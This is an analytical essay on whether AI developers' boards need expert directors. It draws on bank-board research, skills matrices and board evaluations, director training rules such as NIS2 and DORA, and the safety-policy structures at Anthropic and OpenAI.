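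Hau and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of the studies support their original finding. But their table leaves out Minton and colleagues and Almandoz and Tilcsik, and many of its entries measure returns in years without a crisis. High returns in good years can come from taking the risks that later cause a bank to fail, so the table is better evidence that expertise helps profits than that it prevents failure.

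They scored German boards again in 2023. Since 2009, German law has required a bank's supervisory board to have the necessary knowledge as a whole, and has expected each member to understand the bank's business. At the 17 banks remaining from the original sample, scores had risen only slightly, and the boards weak in 2008 were generally still weak. Germany had in effect adopted a combined rule, but the regulator had rejected very few candidates, so the rule changed few boards.

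### How the findings fit together

The American data do not fit the idea that a few experts help and too many do harm. Minton and colleagues got much the same results when they asked only whether a board had at least one financial expert. The idea could still explain why the German results differ from those of Almandoz and Tilcsik. The directors of Germany's state-owned banks met on average only 0.39 of the six criteria for financial experience, so almost any addition would have been useful, whereas Almandoz and Tilcsik were worried about boards on which bankers filled half the seats.

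It seems more likely that expertise both helps directors see a risk accurately and makes them more willing to take it. Which effect is stronger would depend on whom the experts work for and whether the situation resembles what they already know. Directors of German state banks approved investments in American securities that few of them understood, so more knowledge would mainly have helped them see the risk. Experts at large American banks may have understood the risk and accepted it on the shareholders' behalf. Bankers on the board of a fast-growing community bank may have wrongly believed they understood it. No single study has tested this account, but it is consistent with all of them.

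The studies also measured different outcomes. Hau and Thum measured losses, Minton and colleagues looked mainly at share prices and volatility, and Almandoz and Tilcsik studied bank failure. As the worked example shows, a board can serve its shareholders well on average and still take a substantial risk of ruin.

Limits that the board sets in advance may restrain confident directors and help uninformed ones. *Risk governance*, a study of American bank holding companies, found that companies performed significantly better when their boards had adopted formal practices for deciding how much risk to accept. HBOS had no group-wide statement of how much risk it would accept until November 2007. Before anybody sees a model's test results, an AI developer's board could likewise decide which results would block its release.

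### What carries over to AI

Bank directors could at least look at past losses. If 200 out of 10,000 similar mortgages have defaulted, the underlying rate is very probably between 1.7% and 2.3%, provided borrowers default independently. HBOS's retail division had a long record of this kind, and the FCA and PRA thought it helped the division judge its potential losses. The corporate division had much poorer data and lost far more, though mortgages were also safer loans.

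The most severe AI risks have no such record. Suppose a developer has released ten models without a catastrophe. A 26% risk per release would still produce that record about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the record can't rule out even a very high risk. The record is even weaker evidence if each model can do things the previous one could not. There is also no agreed measure of danger to compare with a limit, as a bank compares its capital with its loans. Even agreed measures can mislead. In June 2007 HBOS's capital was well above the regulatory minimum and in line with its competitors'.

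This counts against setting a high bar for each director's expertise. A board made up entirely of AI specialists, making decisions about models unlike any before them, would closely resemble the boards that worried Almandoz and Tilcsik. One difference is that bankers on a bank's board have mostly spent their careers making loans, while a safety researcher's job is to find out how models fail. That may give some protection against overconfidence, but nobody has tested whether it does.

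The lack of records strengthens the case for requiring a modest minimum of expertise from every director. Directors who have no loss figures to check must judge the reasoning in a safety report, and the HBOS board suggests what happens when most of them can't. But a little knowledge may have made the cooperative banks' entrepreneurs bolder, so the basics that every AI director learns should include how weak the evidence is, for example why ten uneventful releases prove little.

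The effect on the case for a collective test is mixed. Without settled measures, the board has more need of several specialists who can disagree with each other, and HBOS would have failed any serious test of its non-executives' knowledge of banking. But Dunstone's answer shows how easily a director can assume that another director has the expertise. The HBOS executives are another reason to count people who have built models separately from people who have tested them. The bank evidence also gives an AI developer some reason to keep the combined number of both kinds of specialist below half of the board. On a board of nine that means no more than four, which leaves room for the three suggested earlier.

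None of this deals with the possibility that experts see a danger clearly and accept it because others will bear the losses. *Financial Expertise of Directors* (Güner, Malmendier and Tate, 2006) found a related problem outside banking. When commercial bankers joined companies' boards, the companies raised more outside finance, but most of it went to firms with good credit and poor investment opportunities. An AI specialist with a stake in a chip maker might similarly favour buying more computing power than the developer needs. The public's losses from a catastrophe could far exceed anything the developer's shareholders could lose, so the gap in the worked example would be much wider. Requiring more knowledge of each director, or of the board as a whole, would not close it.

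## Whether skills matrices and board evaluations measure what a board can do

Every rule on board competence depends on someone being able to tell how much the directors know. Companies mostly rely on skills matrices and board evaluations to judge this. A company can fill in a matrix before a new director has attended a meeting, so the matrix is useful for recruitment but easy to get wrong.

### Building a matrix

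The company starts with its strategy and main risks, and works out which subjects the board must understand to oversee them. The board of a frontier AI developer needs at least technical, security, policy and commercial knowledge.

How much a skills matrix reveals about a board depends heavily on how narrowly it defines each skill. After the crashes of its 737 Max aircraft, Boeing settled a shareholder lawsuit for $237 million and agreed to appoint a director with expertise in airplane safety. *Specialist Directors* (Shapira and Nili, 2024) reports that Boeing also agreed to have at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety oversight. The second promise is much easier to keep, because an engineer who has never worked on an aircraft could count towards the three. An AI developer whose matrix has a column for "technology" would have the same problem, since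 someone who once ran a retailer's website could qualify.

Next, the company defines the levels, so that two people rating the same director would give the same score. For technical knowledge at an AI developer, the scale might look like this:

| Level | What the director can do | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Cannot explain what a safety test measures | No check needed |
| 1 | Can explain the main results of a safety report and how they might mislead | An outsider questions the director about a report they have not seen before |
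| 2 | Can find weaknesses in a test without help | Examples of tests the director has designed or reviewed |
| 3 | Has recently led such work and can challenge the company's own specialists | The same, plus the opinion of specialists outside the company |

Someone then rates the directors, and someone else checks the ratings. The company compares the results with the levels it needs and acts on any gaps. Ratings should also expire, because a director who last tested a model three years ago knows about models the company has probably replaced several times since.

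### Nine directors on paper

This is how the matrix might look for the example board of nine:

| Director | Technical | Security | Policy | Commercial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety researcher | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Cybersecurity executive | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Lawyer who ran a government agency | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Retired diplomat | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| University president | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
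| Former retail chief executive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Former finance director | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| First investor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Second investor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The same ratings give very different results depending on the test.

| Test | Technical | Security | Policy | Commercial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one director at level 2 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| At least two directors at level 2 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
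| Every director at level 1 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

A company that wanted a good result could choose the first test, so companies should decide which test to use before they fill in the ratings.

If the safety researcher resigns, the board fails even the first test, because nobody else has any technical knowledge. It also fails the second test on security, where the researcher was one of only two directors at level 2 or above. The security gap would be easy to overlook because that column still contains a 3. The company can find these weak points in advance by removing each director from the matrix in turn and running the tests again. On this board of nine, the departure of any one of four directors (the researcher, the cybersecurity executive, the lawyer or the diplomat) would cause a new failure on the second test.

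Adding up the scores would hide all this. The ratings in the matrix total 32. Suppose a former finance minister replaces the researcher and scores 3 on policy, 3 on commercial knowledge and nothing in the other two columns. The total would still be 32, but the technical column would be empty.

### How far to trust the ratings

The *Governance Review* (2025) by APRA, Australia's financial regulator, describes common faults in skills matrices. Some companies define the skills they need too vaguely or too narrowly, or do not consider how to measure them. Some set no minimum for individual directors. Many rely heavily on directors' assessments of themselves and do not verify the ratings. APRA found these faults in every industry it supervises, but most often at small banks and in parts of the pension sector.

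In 2021, APRA reviewed a group of customer-owned banks and found that almost half of their boards had at most one director with current industry experience. This shows that a regulated bank's board can lack current expertise in the bank's business, even under a standard that already required the board to have the necessary skills collectively. It doesn't show how many skills matrices were wrong, because the finding is about the boards and not their matrices.

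Some pension fund boards fell short of their own matrices, for example by having too few directors with adequate skills in investment or risk management. In those cases the matrix worked, since it revealed the gap, but the board failed to close it.

APRA reports these faults as a supervisor and gives few figures. The United States has better data, and companies there have adopted matrices without any rule requiring them. Becher, Lowry and Wilson (2025), in *The Changing Landscape of Corporate Governance Disclosure*, searched the annual shareholder documents of about 2,000 companies from 2011 to 2021 and found that the share with a matrix rose from under 5% to nearly 65%.

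Most of these matrices only tick the skills each director has. If a tick meant level 1 or above, the university president on the example board would get the same mark on policy as the lawyer who ran a government agency. Some companies publish only the number of directors with each skill, which is enough for a collective test if the reader can trust the count.

Readers often find it hard to check a tick against the director's published biography. Becher and colleagues found only 62% of the average director's matrix skills in the biography, even when they accepted related words. The other 38% may be real skills that a short biography leaves out, and Becher and colleagues count recording such skills as one of the matrix's advantages.

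The researchers used two measures to look for exaggeration. The first counts directors who suddenly gain a skill in the matrix from one year to the next, at companies that were weak in that skill compared with their peers. The second counts people who sit on two boards that both list the same skill, but who have it according to only one of the companies. By these measures, 9–10% of the yearly entries for directors were inflated, and 19–23% of the companies' yearly matrices were affected.

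Both measures can overstate or understate exaggeration. A director may really have learned about cybersecurity during the year, and two companies may reasonably set different standards for the same skill. But neither measure would detect a director whose only board gave them an undeserved tick from the start. The figures suggest that exaggeration is fairly common, though they don't give a precise rate.

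The timing of the exaggeration is more worrying than the amount. Companies were more likely to exaggerate their directors' skills after a year of poor profits or share returns, or when activist shareholders had targeted them. An AI developer would probably be tempted to do the same after a serious safety incident, when outsiders would most need an honest account of its board.

Becher and colleagues found that a matrix also benefited directors. It increased shareholders' votes for them and made them more likely to keep their seats, and it was associated with more offers from other boards. Investors who decided for themselves how to vote tended to recognise inflated skills. ISS, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, did not, and neither did the investors who usually follow its advice. A frontier developer owned mainly by its founders, staff and a few large backers may have few independent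 investors to notice an exaggeration.

The effect of an inflated rating depends on the test. The example board fails the requirement for two directors at level 2 only in the technical column, so one false entry would be enough for it to pass. To pass the requirement that every director reach level 1, it would need 21 false entries: eight in the technical column, seven in security and six in policy. An individual bar is therefore harder to pass with false entries. But it loses this advantage if the company lowers the definition of level 1, for example to having attended a one-hour briefing, because all 21 entries could then change at once.

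Checking the ratings is the obvious remedy, and even critics of APRA's plans accept some checking. AICD's *Proposed changes to CPS 510 Governance* (2026) objected to the ratings in APRA's draft and suggested asking instead for "clear assessment criteria with ratings that can be verified". So AICD would keep the verification and drop the suggestion of a scoring formula. The Actuaries Institute, which represents Australia's actuaries, would let directors rate themselves on some skills if the chair challenged the ratings, and asked APRA for guidance on how to check the rest.

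A challenge from the chair would work for commercial knowledge, which most chairs have, but would work badly for the technical column of an AI developer's skills matrix unless the chair were a specialist. The company would need an outside examiner for that column, at least for anyone it counted as an expert.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Even an accurate matrix only shows what skills and experience directors have, and the board can still fail to use them. Silicon Valley Bank's parent, like other listed American companies, had to explain in its annual proxy statement to shareholders why it chose each director. The bank collapsed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's review, published that April, concluded that its "board of directors and management failed to manage their risks", a line APRA quotes.

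A company writes its proxy statement before anything has gone wrong, to explain why shareholders should vote for its candidates, so it has every reason to dwell on their strengths. A regulator writes a review of this kind afterwards and judges what the board did. Both can be accurate because they measure different things. A director may have spent 20 years managing risk elsewhere and still not press a chief executive whose bank is growing quickly.

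The collapse is therefore not evidence that the bank exaggerated its directors' skills, and careful ratings from 0 to 3 instead of ticks might not have given any warning. One failed bank also can't show how well such disclosures predict failure in general. That would require comparing earlier disclosures from many banks, including banks that survived.

An AI developer should keep its skills matrix separate from its record of the board's conduct. A score of 3 in the technical column means that a director could find the flaw in a safety report, but the matrix does not record whether that director read the report, raised the flaw or persuaded anyone.

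### What an evaluation adds

A good evaluation tries to answer that question. The reviewer can sit in on meetings and note who speaks, who questions the chief executive, and whether anyone questions the experts. Shapira and Nili warn of "authority bias", in which the other directors defer too readily to a specialist, and a reviewer who attends meetings might see this happen.

Directors say things in private interviews that they would not say in front of each other. The reviewer might ask the retired diplomat why they voted for the last release, and ask the safety staff whether a question from the board had ever changed their plans. If the diplomat can only say that the researcher seemed happy, the board has less collective knowledge than its skills matrix suggests.

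Agendas and minutes also help show how a board spends its time. In one review, APRA found that many boards spent less than 30% of their time on forward-looking strategy and risk oversight. An AI developer could work out in an afternoon how much of its board's time goes to model safety.

It is hard to judge a board by its past decisions, because it makes few important ones and luck affects how they turn out. In the voting model used earlier, a board of three experts and six literate directors had an 86% chance of deciding correctly, and one of three experts and six uninformed directors had a 74% chance. Over ten decisions, the weaker board would get at least nine right about 22% of the time, and the stronger one would get fewer than nine right about 42% of the time. A reviewer who only counted good and bad outcomes could easily rank the two boards the wrong way round.

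A reviewer can avoid rewarding luck by checking which weaknesses the directors raised at the time. But if the reviewer knows what later went wrong, some weaknesses will seem more obvious than they were.

An exercise could avoid both problems. The reviewer gives the directors a realistic safety report with several known flaws, and each director lists the flaws they find. The board then meets and agrees on a single list. Suppose the nine directors find seven flaws between them but the board's list has only four. The other three were lost in the discussion, as we would expect from the hidden-profile experiments, and no skills matrix could reveal that loss. The individual lists also show who meets the individual bar, so the exercise tests both each director and the whole board. Its main weakness is that directors who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than they do for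 an ordinary meeting with 300 pages of papers.

### Internal and external reviews

In an internal evaluation, the chair or another director usually runs the process, often with a questionnaire. This is cheap, and the people involved know the company well. But directors have to work with each other afterwards, so few will write that a colleague doesn't understand the business. A chair who runs the evaluation is also in an awkward position if their own performance is the main problem.

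An outside reviewer can compare the board with others and may get franker answers. However, the board normally chooses and pays the reviewer, who may hope for more work from the company. At an AI developer, a general governance consultant might also be unable to tell whether a director had asked a good question about a safety test. The review team would need a technical specialist with no ties to the developer, and such people are scarce for the same reasons as suitable directors.

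APRA has found weaknesses in board reviews. Some assess the board as a whole but not its committees or individual directors. Some rely entirely on directors' opinions of themselves and each other. Some chairs neither lead the review nor make sure the board deals with the recommendations.

In March 2025, APRA proposed that significant financial institutions, broadly the larger ones, should commission an independent review of the board, its committees and each director at least every three years. The reviewer would assess, among other things, the quality of reports to the board, the workload, relations with senior managers, how well the board makes decisions, and whether the skills matrix fits the company's strategy. The institution would have to send the result to APRA. Smaller institutions could continue with internal reviews, because APRA thought independent ones might be disproportionately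 expensive.

APRA's June 2026 draft kept the three-yearly review for significant institutions. APRA also wanted every company to consider in its annual assessment whether its skills matrix was still appropriate, and to show progress on the recommendations it had accepted. Because this covers only accepted recommendations, a board could avoid acting on awkward ones by rejecting them. An AI developer could close this gap by publishing the recommendations it rejects, with its reasons.

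AICD supported the three-yearly cycle for significant institutions but wanted most of the detail moved into guidance. It strongly opposed the draft's yearly performance objectives for individual directors, arguing that a few indicators can't capture good oversight. This objection is strong for AI because a target for how many releases a director questions would encourage pointless questions, and a target for approving releases on time would be worse.

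According to AICD, a draft of the Australian stock exchange's new governance principles no longer asks listed companies to disclose a skills matrix and drops the set three-year cycle for independent board reviews. AICD expects many companies to keep using a matrix, but outsiders would see fewer of them if the draft is adopted.

An AI developer could release several generations of models between three-yearly reviews. It could run the flaw-finding exercise, which takes perhaps a day, before each major release and hold the full review less often than that.

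### Whether evaluations change anything

APRA's case for outside reviews rests mainly on its supervisors' experience. Regulators in other countries also told it that they valued independent checks on boards and directors. This evidence is a reasonable basis for a rule, but it can't show how much the reviews themselves improve oversight. A board that welcomes criticism will probably commission a tougher review, act on it and oversee the company well, but it might have overseen the company just as well without the review.

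A rule that requires outside reviews only at larger institutions would allow a better test. Researchers could compare institutions just large enough to need a review with those just too small, and see whether the first group filled more of its skills gaps or had fewer serious problems over the following years. The groups would be similar in most other ways, but researchers would have to account for other rules that also treat significant institutions more strictly.

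A single developer can't run such a comparison, but it can check whether a review led to changes. If the reviewer says that the board relies on one technical expert, the board should have a second one a year later. If two consecutive reviews report the same finding, the evaluation measured the board correctly but didn't lead to a change.

Shapira and Nili worry about a worse outcome, "board washing", in which a company advertises its expert directors and this draws attention away from how it behaves. Skills matrices make this easier, and a favourable evaluation could have the same effect if the company publishes only a summary. Publishing the evaluation's method, the reviewer's name and the main criticisms would make board washing harder.

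### Credentials and judgement

Supporters of a collective test can fairly reply that individual credentials are a poor guide to judgement too. A doctorate in machine learning shows that someone once knew the subject well, but not whether they notice weak evidence, change their mind when they should or stand up to a chief executive. The bank studies suggest that experts are sometimes overconfident, and a regulator that checked only qualifications would have approved many directors of banks that failed.

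The reply is correct, but it does not favour either approach. A collective test depends on credentials as much as an individual test does, since someone has to decide which directors count as experts. If a company can't recognise good judgement in one director, combining its assessments of nine directors won't solve that problem.

Credentials help rule people out, because someone who has never seen a safety test is very unlikely to spot a subtle flaw in one. They help much less in choosing between two candidates who have both run such tests for years.

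The Actuaries Institute would leave behaviour out of the matrix and deal with it through fitness assessments and performance reviews. A score is less useful than a reviewer's account of a meeting where a director kept asking about a failed test after the chief executive tried to move on.

A reviewer can examine the record of a director who has served for two years, but a new candidate has no record on that board. An AI developer appointing its first directors will have to rely mostly on credentials and references, though it could also ask each candidate to work through a flawed safety report before offering them a seat.

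## Whether training can bring a generalist director up to the bar

How well training works determines whether a company has to apply an individual bar before it appoints directors. If a retired diplomat can learn to follow a safety report, the company can appoint the diplomat and teach them afterwards. If most generalists can't learn this, the company has to test candidates first, and the bar will exclude many people who know about governments or finance.

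The earlier voting example assumed that learning could raise a director's accuracy from 55% to 70%, but nobody knows whether a course could produce that gain.

### The duty to learn

European law already requires some board members to take training, though in cybersecurity rather than AI safety. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), usually called NIS2, covers companies that it classes as "essential" or "important". Article 20, reproduced in *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*, requires a company's management body to approve and oversee its cybersecurity measures, and requires the body's members to take training. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), members need enough knowledge to identify and assess cyber risks, and NIS2 makes them personally accountable.

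DORA, the EU law on financial firms' digital resilience, puts more weight than NIS2 on what directors actually learn. Florence School of Banking and Finance's *Digital operational resilience starts at the top* quotes Article 5(4), under which members must "actively keep up to date with sufficient knowledge and skills" to assess technology risk. Regular training is one way to do this. A director who sat through a course and learned nothing might satisfy the training duty in NIS2, but would not satisfy DORA. Under the full wording in *ICT risk management*, an online copy of the law's text, training should also be in proportion to the risk, so the directors of a frontier AI developer would need a lot of it.

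Both duties fall on each member, so a board can't comply by sending only its security specialist on the course.

The draft guidelines from ESMA and EBA set deadlines for banks to train new board members. A new member should receive key information within one month and finish induction within six. If the member lacks some required knowledge, training should fill the gap before they start if possible, and within a year at the latest. The training should also cover how the bank uses AI.

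A year is too long for an AI developer, because a new director could vote on several releases before reaching the bar. The company could instead invite future directors to attend meetings as observers and give them a seat once they can explain a safety report.

The draft has extra safeguards for board members in a supervisory role whom the board did not choose, such as those appointed by a local council. The bank should assess them as soon as they take office, train them to fill any gaps, and deal with concerns about their suitability within six to twelve months. It may also document and monitor their decisions in the meantime. An AI developer could use the same approach if an outside body elects some of its directors, although management could use the monitoring to put pressure on them.

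The European Central Bank relies on training to teach bank directors the basics of technology risk, and on recruitment to bring in expertise. According to Skadden's *ECB Mandates Board Expertise in Addressing ICT and Security Risks* (2024), it expects every board member to understand technology risk and to train at least once a year. It also expects at least one non-executive to have recent practical expertise, and suggests five years of experience as an adequate threshold.

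### Hours and content

National guidance on NIS2 suggests that the training will be short. *NIS-2-Geschäftsleitungsschulung* (2025), from Germany's cybersecurity agency BSI, cites an average of four hours and a minimum frequency of once every three years, both from the government's explanation of the bill. The four hours come from a half-day course that the government "freely assumed" to estimate costs, according to the passage as quoted by HiSolutions (2025), a consultancy.

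The final guidance, BSI's *Schulung für Geschäftsleitungen* (2026), drops both figures. It recommends a thorough first course and regular follow-ups, whose length and timing depend on the company's risks and what its leaders already know. The German training duty applies to the people who manage and represent a company, which seems to leave out most supervisory boards. An AI developer would need to focus on its non-executives instead, because they probably have the most to learn.

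The Netherlands applies its duty to every member of the board. Staatsblad's *Cyberbeveiligingsbesluit* (2026), a decree in the Dutch official gazette, took effect on 15 August 2026. Boards have two years to comply, according to Digital Government's *What obligations does the Cyberbeveiligingswet impose?*. Before the decree took effect, companies told researchers working for the government that they expected the training to take nearly five hours per director at medium-sized companies and nearly nine at large ones. Hong Kong's 24 hours for first-time directors is much more, but it covers a director's whole job.

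The two countries require similar training content. Directors should learn how to identify and assess risks, what the company can do about them, and how the risks and the countermeasures affect its services. BSI would not accept a course that covered only the countermeasures. BSI doesn't aim to turn directors into experts. It recommends case studies and simulated crises alongside lectures.

The most useful part of the German guidance for an AI developer is probably its list of sample questions. Each comes with a helpful answer and some answers that should prompt further questions. One of the latter is that the IT department handles the matter and the leadership has no overview. A similar list for model safety might include "we tested it the same way as the last model" among the answers that directors should not accept.

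### What studies have measured

Most records of director training show only who attended. The Dutch certificate gives the director's name, the dates, the topics and the provider. German companies have to keep similar records, and BSI acknowledges that these can prove attendance but not that anyone learned enough. BSI requires no exam and would instead look for signs of learning in the records of later decisions, which is sensible but slow.

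India's exam tests knowledge, but it doesn't measure whether those who pass go on to oversee companies better. Studies that compare trained directors with similar untrained ones are hard to find, if any exist.

Research on AI training for directors seems to be at an even earlier stage. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) concludes from a survey that the people responsible for governing AI in finance lack the technical literacy to do it. The respondents chose to take part, which the paper suggests probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. The survey is some evidence that training is needed, but it can't show that training would work.

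The closest good evidence comes from a randomised trial with deputy ministers in Pakistan, who are civil servants. According to the World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?*, some officials received *Mastering 'Metrics*, an introduction to inferring cause and effect from data, while others received a self-help book. They then had to summarise their book and write about how they would use it. In the trial's registration, Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2022) add that the books' authors gave lectures and that the essays were competitive. Since the comparison group also had a book and assignments, attention alone is unlikely to explain the results.

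*Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, 2022) reports that the training raised officials' scores in national exams on research methods and public policy by 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move an official from the 50th percentile to between the 69th and the 79th. Officials also said they valued quantitative evidence more, by 1.32 standard deviations, and they commissioned 300% more randomised trials.

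These large effects suggest that experienced people without a technical background can learn to judge evidence better. The exam results are more convincing than the stated attitudes, since officials may have repeated what the course taught them to value. However, the officials did much more work than a nine-hour course would require, and directors with several other jobs might not write the essays. The course taught general reasoning about evidence, which is only part of what an AI developer's director needs.

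Someone who knows how to judge evidence may still not act on it. *Training Policy Makers in Econometrics*, a paper on the trial, cites research in which policymakers reasoned selectively to justify their first choices. A director who approved the last three releases may likewise be reluctant to find fault with the fourth.

A directors' institute could run a similar trial on AI. It would recruit experienced directors without technical backgrounds, teach a random half of them to read safety reports, and count the planted flaws each director found in a new report. It would need about 64 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation. A single developer with eight generalists couldn't learn much from its own trial, but several developers could pay for a larger one together.

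### What a director could learn

A realistic course would teach directors to read an evaluation report, recognise what a test can't show, and ask what would change the conclusion.

Suppose an AI developer wants to know whether its new model would help amateurs plan a dangerous laboratory procedure. Staff ask 40 volunteers to try with the model and 40 without it, and report "no significant difference". An untrained director may conclude that the model gives no help, while a trained one would ask how large a difference the test could have detected.

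If 5% of people succeed without the model and 15% succeed with it, the model triples the danger. But a trial of this size would miss that difference about four times in five, using a standard test of statistical significance. The director only has to ask for this calculation, which the staff can do in a few minutes.

The director should also know that a test covers only the methods the testers tried. If the volunteers had an hour each, the result is weak evidence of what someone could do in a month. A model that fails a task in testing might still succeed with a more skilful user.

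Before the vote, the director could ask the staff which test result would have led them to advise against release. If they can't name one, the test had little bearing on their advice.

None of this requires the director to write code. About 20 hours of teaching, followed by practice on several old reports, might be enough for most capable people. A board could test this guess for itself with the flaw-finding exercise described earlier.

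Judging a new research result is much harder. Suppose the developer's researchers have invented a way to detect a model's hidden abilities by examining its internal workings, and the chief executive proposes to use it in place of a month of testing. To evaluate the proposal, a director would need to know how earlier methods had failed, whether the researchers had compared theirs with the best alternative, and whether a result from small models was likely to hold for a much larger one. People learn to make these judgments by doing such research for years.

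| Question for the board | What a trained generalist could do | What still needs a specialist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the evidence support the report's conclusion? | Notice that a test was small or a claim too broad | Say which other test would have found the danger |
| Did the testers try hard enough? | Ask how long they spent and whether outsiders also tried | Judge whether they used the best methods available |
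| Should the company rely on a new safety technique? | Ask who has tried to make it fail | Judge whether those attempts were any good |

A company can therefore let directors meet a low individual bar after they are appointed, as long as they do so before they vote on a release. But it has to recruit its experts. It should also check that generalist candidates are willing and able to learn. One way is to give them an hour's lesson before showing them the flawed report suggested earlier, since how much they learn from the lesson matters more than what they knew beforehand.

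### Knowledge that dates

One objection is that anything directors learn about AI will be out of date within months. The Dutch cost estimate shows how easily planners can overlook this. It puts the initial cost of training a board at an average of €7,750 per company and the yearly cost after that at €388, or 5% of the initial figure. The researchers assumed that half of a board's members would leave over ten years, or 5% a year, so the yearly figure covers only training for their replacements, with no refresher training for the directors who stay.

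A course for directors should concentrate on knowledge that lasts, such as the fact that a small trial is weak evidence. The book that officials read in the Pakistani trial, for example, had come out years earlier, in 2014. Facts about a particular model may be useless a year later, so the company can add a short briefing before each release on what has changed since the last one.

This reply has limits. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* argues that the literacy needed to govern a trading system built in-house isn't enough for one that depends on a model licensed from another company. Similarly, directors who learned to read tests of a chatbot may not know what to ask about a model that works unsupervised for days. BSI recommends considering changes in the company's risks when deciding on further training, and ESMA and EBA want banks to update their training plans when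 they introduce new products. An AI developer should retrain its directors when one of its models gains a dangerous new capability, even if they took a course two months earlier.

Specialists need the briefings before each release too, and may be slower than the diplomat to realise it.

### Who does the teaching

The other difficulty is that management usually provides the training. Management knows the company best, but it also has an interest in what directors consider normal. BSI warns that leaders who train only in-house learn how the company does things but can't judge whether its practices are adequate. If an AI developer's safety team teaches the board that 200 test questions are standard practice, a director is unlikely to ask why there weren't 2,000.

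Training can also change what people care about. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen's *Altruism in governance* (2024), another randomised trial in Pakistan, found that teaching junior deputy ministers about the usefulness of empathy raised their altruism by at least 0.4 standard deviations. Their blood donations doubled, but only when the blood bank asked for their exact blood type. A course that emphasised the downsides of delay could make directors more willing to approve releases, even if everything it taught was true. A course run by campaigners against AI could make them less willing.

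The Dutch government had planned to require an independent trainer, but dropped the idea after small and medium-sized businesses said in a public consultation that hiring one would be a burden. That is a fair complaint from a small manufacturer, but not from a frontier AI developer, which could easily afford the fee.

BSI suggests that outsiders teach the general material and the company's own experts teach the company-specific material. This would work for AI if the non-executives, rather than the chief executive, chose the outside teacher. The teacher could use safety reports from several developers to show directors where their own company does less than others. Staff would still have to explain the company's models and tests, but the board could ask to hear from both those who disagreed with a past release and those who supported it.

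## Whether the knowledge needed to oversee a frontier AI developer can be divided

Training can give most directors the basics, but how much they need to understand for themselves depends on the decision the board is making. A board can leave a subject to its specialists if the other directors can use the specialists' conclusion without understanding the reasoning behind it. This works for much of a board's business, but not for the hardest decisions about safety.

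### The decisions that reach the board

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, requires a Risk Report every three to six months on what Anthropic's models could do, how the company limits the danger and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees hold no equity in Anthropic and elect part of its board.

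| Matter | Role of Anthropic's board |
| --- | --- |
| Changing the policy | Approves the change, in consultation with the LTBT |
| An ordinary Risk Report and the releases that follow from it | Receives the report and the decision |
| A Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals | Must approve it, as must the LTBT |
| Choosing outside reviewers for a Risk Report | Gives its views, but the LTBT has to approve the choice |
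| Possible breaches of the policy | Receives quarterly updates, and prompt notice of confirmed breaches that pose a material safety risk |

Anthropic uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for the argument that a model adds relatively little danger because other developers' models already pose similar risks. The board has to approve the report only if this argument plays a "major role" in the decision to go ahead. The Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who would otherwise decide without the board, interprets the policy and so apparently also judges whether the board's approval is needed.

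At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and management accepts or rejects the recommendations. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees those decisions. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described that framework as the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks.

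OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require safeguards and even halt a release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's restructuring. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had delayed releases. Its members may therefore need to understand test results before a release, while Anthropic's directors usually see such results after management has decided.

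A change to a developer's safety policy can matter more than any single release. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training a model that reached a given threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that competitors' progress was part of the reasoning and that a board member defended the more flexible approach. To vote on such a change, a director has to judge both how well tests detect danger and what the developer would lose by pausing.

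A board that looks only at public releases may also act too late. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), published by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that developers will use their most advanced systems internally first, possibly with fewer safeguards than customers get. It proposes a separate body to oversee internal use. Anthropic's policy now partly covers internal use by giving the company 30 days to publish an analysis if it finds that a model used internally could pose significantly more risk of certain kinds than the models it has already analysed. But staff can already be using the model before the analysis is published.

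### One model in two forms

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released a single model in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable is open to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available by application to organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that OpenAI also gives only vetted users unrestricted access to its models with strong hacking abilities.

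Anthropic's policy gives such decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, so its board may not have voted on this one. But anyone overseeing a release like this would face questions in all four fields.

| Field | Question | What the answer depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical | How dangerous is the model without safeguards, and how often do they fail? | Who will have access and how hard they will try |
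| Security | Could someone steal the model or get into a vetted user's account? | How valuable the model's abilities are to a thief |
| Policy | Who should get the restricted form, and how will governments react? | What the model can do and how well users protect it |
| Commercial | How much business will the restrictions cost? | How strict the safeguards have to be |

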